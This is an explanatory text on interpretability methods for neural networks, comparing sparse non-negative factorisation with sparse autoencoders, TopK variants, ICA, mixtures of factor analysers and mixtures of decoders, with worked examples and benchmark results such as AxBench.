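Each column of W is a group of SAE features, and the matching column of DW is the direction the group adds to the model's activations. This method merges features that are active in the same patches, whereas recursive SNMF merges features that use similar neurons. A user can paint a group onto part of the image by changing its row of H, or alter what the group depicts by changing its column of W.

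Goodfire fitted a separate factorisation to each image and found that three to eight groups usually gave the most intuitive parts. With three groups, one image separated into a galloping horse, a grassy field and background trees. Some SAE features encode position, which produced stripes along the image borders, so Goodfire removed those features before fitting.

In another image, one group represented a cat's head. The SAE had no single feature for a cat's head, only narrower ones such as cat eyes and fur around the face. Painting with the whole group produced a cat's head, while painting with only its strongest feature produced a different creature. This is direct evidence that a group can produce something its strongest feature cannot, but it is a single selected example with no reported success rate. Many other groups consisted mostly of one feature, so grouping would have added little.

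Researchers have grouped SAE features in language models too. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) fits topic models, which are close relatives of NMF, to SAE features instead of word counts. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) clusters features in Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups by their responses to different tasks. Texts that strongly activated the same group had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.43 for texts from different groups. Suppressing the groups most closely linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did.

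Such groups also depend on the SAE's dictionary. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B activate together in clusters, especially in small SAEs. Repeating the grouping with SAEs of several sizes would show which groups persist.

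## How does sparse factorisation compare with sparse autoencoders and other decompositions?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes activations in almost the same form as semi-NMF. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard version. For an activation vector x, the reconstruction is

b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_k w_k, with h_a = ReLU(e_a · x + c_a)

Here w_a is feature a, which may have negative entries, and h_a is its coefficient, which ReLU keeps non-negative. Training sets the features, the encoder vectors e_a, the offsets c_a and the bias b. Collecting the features in a matrix W and the coefficients of all inputs in a matrix H gives X ≈ WH plus a bias, where only H has to be non-negative. The bias is a minor difference because it acts like one more feature whose coefficient is always 1.

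The sparse autoencoder's training objective is the squared error plus λ times the sum of h_a‖w_a‖. The second term is Hoyer's L1 penalty with each coefficient h_a multiplied by the length of its feature w_a. Without this extra factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the features to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

SNMF and SAEs differ mainly in where they apply sparsity. SNMF makes W sparse by limiting the number of neurons in each feature, but a token may contain any number of features. An SAE makes H sparse, so each token has few active features, but a feature may involve every neuron.

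For example, a token might have the activations (4, 2, −2, 6). An SNMF with two neurons per feature might have the features (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 3), and non-negative least squares gives each a coefficient of 2. An SAE might instead have a single feature for this pattern, (2, 1, −1, 3). If its encoder vector is the feature divided by 15 and its offset is −0.1, the coefficient is 30/15 − 0.1 = 1.9. Another SAE feature, (0, 1, 1, 0), has an inner product of 0 with the activations, so with an offset of −0.1, ReLU sets its coefficient to zero. The SAE describes the token with one feature and a squared error of 0.15, while SNMF uses two features and has no error. Each SNMF feature is easier to trace to particular neurons because it involves only two.

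SAEs also tend to have more features than the activations have dimensions. With d + 1 or more features, semi-NMF can exactly reproduce any table with d rows, so the sign constraint on H has no effect by itself, and only sparsity can make the features informative.

### What does a one-pass encoder cost?

To code a new input, SNMF solves an optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes all the coefficients in one pass through its encoder. The SAE is much faster, but its code may not be the best sparse code for its features. The amortisation gap is how far the SAE's code falls short of the best one. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

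A sparse autoencoder with a single-layer ReLU encoder cannot always compute the correct coefficients, as an example with two neurons and three features shows. Let the features be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Every input is a non-negative mixture of at most two of them. If the encoder vectors equal the features and the offsets are zero, the input (3, 1) gets the correct coefficients, 3, 1 and 0. The input (1, −2) gets 1, 0 and 1, which reconstruct it as (0, −1), with a squared error of 2. The correct coefficients are 3, 0 and 2. Changing the first encoder vector to (1, −1) corrects the first coefficient for this input but lowers it from 3 to 2 for (3, 1). No encoder vector and offset work for all inputs, because the correct first coefficient follows one linear formula for mixtures of features 1 and 2 and another for mixtures of features 1 and 3, while a ReLU unit follows a single linear formula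 wherever it is active.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that an encoder of this form must have a gap if there are more features than dimensions and inputs can contain any combination of up to K features, with K at least 2. This holds even when a better method could recover the codes. Real activations might be easier, since a model may use only some of the possible combinations.

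O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features per input. They paired the recovered features with the true ones and scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered coefficients. When the methods had to learn both the features and the codes, sparse coding, which solves for each input separately, scored over 10 per cent higher than the SAE. Part of this lead may arise because they drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution, so about half would be negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot output negative values. A separate test avoids this problem by comparing two encoders trained to predict the true codes. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder.

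Sparse coding's advantage from solving for each input did not carry over to a language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on 406 million tokens of activations from GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 features each. They had GPT-4o describe 500 features per method and predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for an autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder, which, like the SAE, computes feature activations in one pass. They had not optimised sparse coding for this much data, so it might do better with more tuning.

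SNMF avoids the gap by fitting each token's coefficients separately, but Barez and colleagues say that conventional methods of this kind do not scale to modern language models.

### Winner-take-all in autoencoders

Autoencoders can use winner-take-all selection instead of a penalty, and the result depends on which entries compete. Suppose an encoder produces these values for a batch of three inputs, and only three may remain:

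| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Feature 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Keeping the largest value for each feature leaves 9, 8 and 5. Every feature is used, but inputs 2 and 3 have no active features. Keeping the largest value for each input leaves 9, 6 and 4, so every input has an active feature, but features 2 and 3 are never active. Keeping the three largest values in the whole batch leaves 9, 8 and 6, so input 3 has no active features.

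In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) kept only a chosen percentage of each hidden unit's activations across a small batch, selecting the largest. Training corrects the network only through these activations. Every unit keeps some activations in every batch, so none stops learning. After training, they switched the selection off and used the ordinary ReLU outputs.

On handwritten digits, the features were very local when each unit kept too many of its activations, and too global to divide the digits into parts when it kept too few. Hoyer had seen a similar effect on faces, where a sparse H produced whole faces. A classifier using features from 2,000 units, each keeping 5 per cent of its activations, got 1.20 per cent of test digits wrong. The error was 1.35 per cent with a k-sparse autoencoder, an earlier design that keeps only the largest activations for each input.

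The TopK SAE is based on that earlier design. It keeps the k largest values for each token, where k is the number of active features, not the rank. Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024 and trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. Barez and colleagues list two advantages over the L1 penalty: the user sets the number of active features directly, usually between 32 and 150, and the surviving coefficients do not shrink.

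*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces TopK's limit on active features per token with a shared limit for the batch, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as setting a separate penalty for activating features on each input, and BatchTopK as setting one penalty for the whole batch. During training, a token's code therefore depends on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this dependence after training, the SAE applies a fixed threshold. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at every sparsity level tested. It also reconstructed activations better than a JumpReLU SAE, but preserved the model's predictions better only at an average of 16 active features per token.

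### Data, scale and unused features

The two approaches have so far operated at very different scales. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Rarer concepts had their own features only in larger SAEs.

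Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, summarise the cost of Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It includes hundreds of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20 per cent of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3. The table compares these projects with the SNMF experiments on language models:

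| | SNMF | Large SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | about 4,000 | 4–16 billion (Gemma Scope) |
| Features | 100–500 | from about 16,000 (Gemma Scope) to 34 million (Claude 3 Sonnet) |
| Training method | alternating updates on the whole table | gradient descent on small batches |
| Coding a new input | solve an optimisation problem | one pass through the encoder |
| Features never active | none on the training data | 2–65% (Claude 3 Sonnet) |
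| Neurons per feature | 1% of the layer in the main tests | no limit |

Nobody has shown how SNMF behaves with billions of tokens. Updating H would be a bigger obstacle than updating W, because H has a column for every token and all of these columns need new values whenever W changes. An SAE avoids this step because its encoder computes each token's coefficients directly from the activations. The least-squares update for W needs only the products XHᵀ and HHᵀ, which a program can add up batch by batch.

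Large SAEs waste part of their capacity on dead features. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens. They found that 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which had about 12 million live features out of 34 million. One remedy, according to Barez and colleagues, is to restart dead features from inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. In SNMF, each row of H has length 1, so every feature is active on some training token, though its column of W may be so small that it contributes almost nothing.

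SAE features can also be harder to link to neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. A feature found there is a direction in the residual stream, and finding the neurons that produce it takes further work.

### Do simpler methods steer better?

The strongest challenge to SAEs came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well different methods detect and steer towards 500 given concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published descriptions of SAE features. The supervised methods could learn from 144 generated texts per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

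The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult, for example because they used a related word in a different sense. The steering score is like the one in the SNMF tests, with an added rating for how well the text follows the user's instruction. These are averages over the four layers:

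| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept and trains it jointly to detect the concept and to steer the model.

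The two SAE rows suggest that SAEs failed at detection and steering for different reasons. Using labelled texts to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many SAEs evidently had a suitable feature whose description was wrong or too narrow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions often focus on single words and miss broader ideas. Choosing features with labelled texts did not improve steering. The SAEs for the smaller model were also at a disadvantage because they came from its base version, while the test used the instruction-tuned version.

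*Steering LLMs?* offers a partial rebuttal. It matches the features of an SAE with the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and keeps only the best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the concepts were different, and prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on those in AxBench. The method also selects concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, so the result does not show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user names. Making H sparser had little effect on steering here, whereas in SNMF the features with the fewest neurons steered best.

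Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance. The concept is given in AxBench and in a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained classifiers for 113 tasks and found that SAE features gave no advantage over the original activations. This is expected, because the features are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information about a concept. But a researcher who asks what makes people click on a headline has no concept to give to a prompt or a supervised method. An SAE can supply thousands of candidates, and the researcher can test which of them predict clicks.

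The distinction is sound, and it applies equally to SNMF, which also finds features without labels. But it only shows that AxBench did not test discovery. Showing that SAEs are especially good at discovery requires comparing them with other methods that need no labels. Several recent papers do this, although those on the three alternatives below do not use SNMF as a baseline.

### Independent component analysis

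Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations have an unusual distribution. If a feature is close to zero on most tokens and large on a few, its values have a sharp peak and a long tail, unlike the bell curve of a Gaussian distribution. Liu and Han found that the features of public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training does not aim for this. They therefore searched for such directions explicitly:

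1. Record a million activation vectors from one layer and scale each to length 1.
2. Subtract the average, then transform the data so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated.
3. Find the rotation of the axes that makes the values along them as non-Gaussian as possible.

Liu and Han attribute ICA's poor reputation partly to software that often failed on language models. On GPT-2 Small, the usual algorithm gave acceptable results in two of 12 layers. Scaling the vectors and accepting a fit once most components had settled raised this to ten.

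Unlike NMF, ICA assumes that the coefficients of different features are uncorrelated. This is a strong assumption for language, where a feature for Monday should usually be active together with one for days in general. ICA also allows negative coefficients, so the positive and negative ends of one component can have different meanings. It cannot find more components than there are dimensions.

Liu and Han found that in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, classifiers limited to a few components did about as well with ICA as with public SAEs, and better than with PCA. They then removed the components most closely linked to one class of text and checked whether this affected detection of that class more than detection of others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or medium number of components were removed, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it when many were removed. Liu and Han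 caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

Most ICA components were only moderately similar to their closest SAE feature. In a sentence about visiting a bank, one component stayed active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE features mostly peaked on single words. ICA therefore seems useful as a low-compute first look at a layer, and may find broader patterns that an SAE splits across several features.

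### Regions with their own directions

NMF and SAEs use the same features for every input. Shafran and colleagues dropped this assumption in *From Directions to Regions*. Its regions come from a statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which describes an activation in region r as

x = μ_r + A_r z + noise

Here μ_r is the centre of the region, the columns of A_r are ten directions of variation, and the entries of z, which may be negative, measure how far the input lies along each direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covers genres of fiction. Its centre promotes words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", and its directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories.

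The model assumes that activations form clusters, each with a few directions of its own. This suits a concept that varies in several ways at once, but is less efficient when independent concepts combine freely. For example, ten concepts that can each be present or absent need ten features in NMF. They have 1,024 possible combinations, and if the clusters had no internal directions, each combination would need its own cluster centre.

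Shafran and colleagues tested whether MFA and other methods could isolate the part of an activation that carries one fact, such as the continent of a city, so that changing it changes the model's answer. A supervised step selected the relevant components for both MFA and the SAEs. MFA beat the SAEs in all eight comparisons, including continents in Gemma 2 2B (85.7 to 71.7 per cent) and multiple-choice answers in Llama (70.5 to 65.6 per cent). PCA beat both on the multiple-choice answers in Llama, with 74.3 per cent. The best supervised method beat MFA in six of the eight comparisons.

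In Gemma, using only the centres made almost no difference for facts about cities. For multiple-choice questions, where the relevant information was the position of the right answer, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 per cent. The directions within regions therefore carry information that the centres lack.

Shafran and colleagues steered models by moving activations towards the centre of a region. The median score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one layer of Llama. Prompting and ReFT-r1 still did better. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently help.

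They also report that interpretable parts made up 96 per cent of MFA's descriptions, weighted by size, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs. This comparison is less convincing because MFA's description has two parts, the centre and the offset from it, while an SAE's may have dozens. The judging methods also differed: people compared groups of similar texts for MFA's offsets, while a language model checked published descriptions for the SAE features.

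### Mixtures of decoders

All the methods so far describe activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, instead replace a whole MLP layer with a mixture of decoders. They start from a limitation of transcoders, which reproduce a layer's output as a sum of a few fixed vectors. If ten features are active, the output has to lie in the ten-dimensional space that their vectors span, which may be too restrictive.

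In a mixture of decoders, each unit is a complete linear transformation. The new layer computes

output = (g₁c₁ + g₂c₂ + … + g_N c_N) ∗ u

where u is the output of an ordinary MLP layer, c_n is a list of scaling factors for unit n, g_n says how active that unit is, and ∗ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Only a few of the g_n are non-zero. If u is (2, −1, 4) and the only active unit has an activity of 1 and the factors (1, 0.5, 2), the output is (2, −0.5, 8). For a different u, the same unit produces an output in a different direction.

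This form also saves memory. For GPT-2, storing a separate matrix for each of the layer's 21,490 units would take about 51 billion numbers, while this form needs 38 million for the whole layer. Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the same level of sparsity, mixtures of decoders reproduced the original layers more accurately than transcoders did, and the two methods performed similarly on 34 detection and steering tasks.

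NMF assumes that a feature always adds the same pattern, in varying amounts. Dropping this assumption makes the reconstruction more accurate but a unit harder to interpret. Multiplying an SNMF feature by the layer's output matrix shows what it adds to the residual stream on any token. In a mixture of decoders, a unit's effect also depends on u, so one has to examine it on many inputs.
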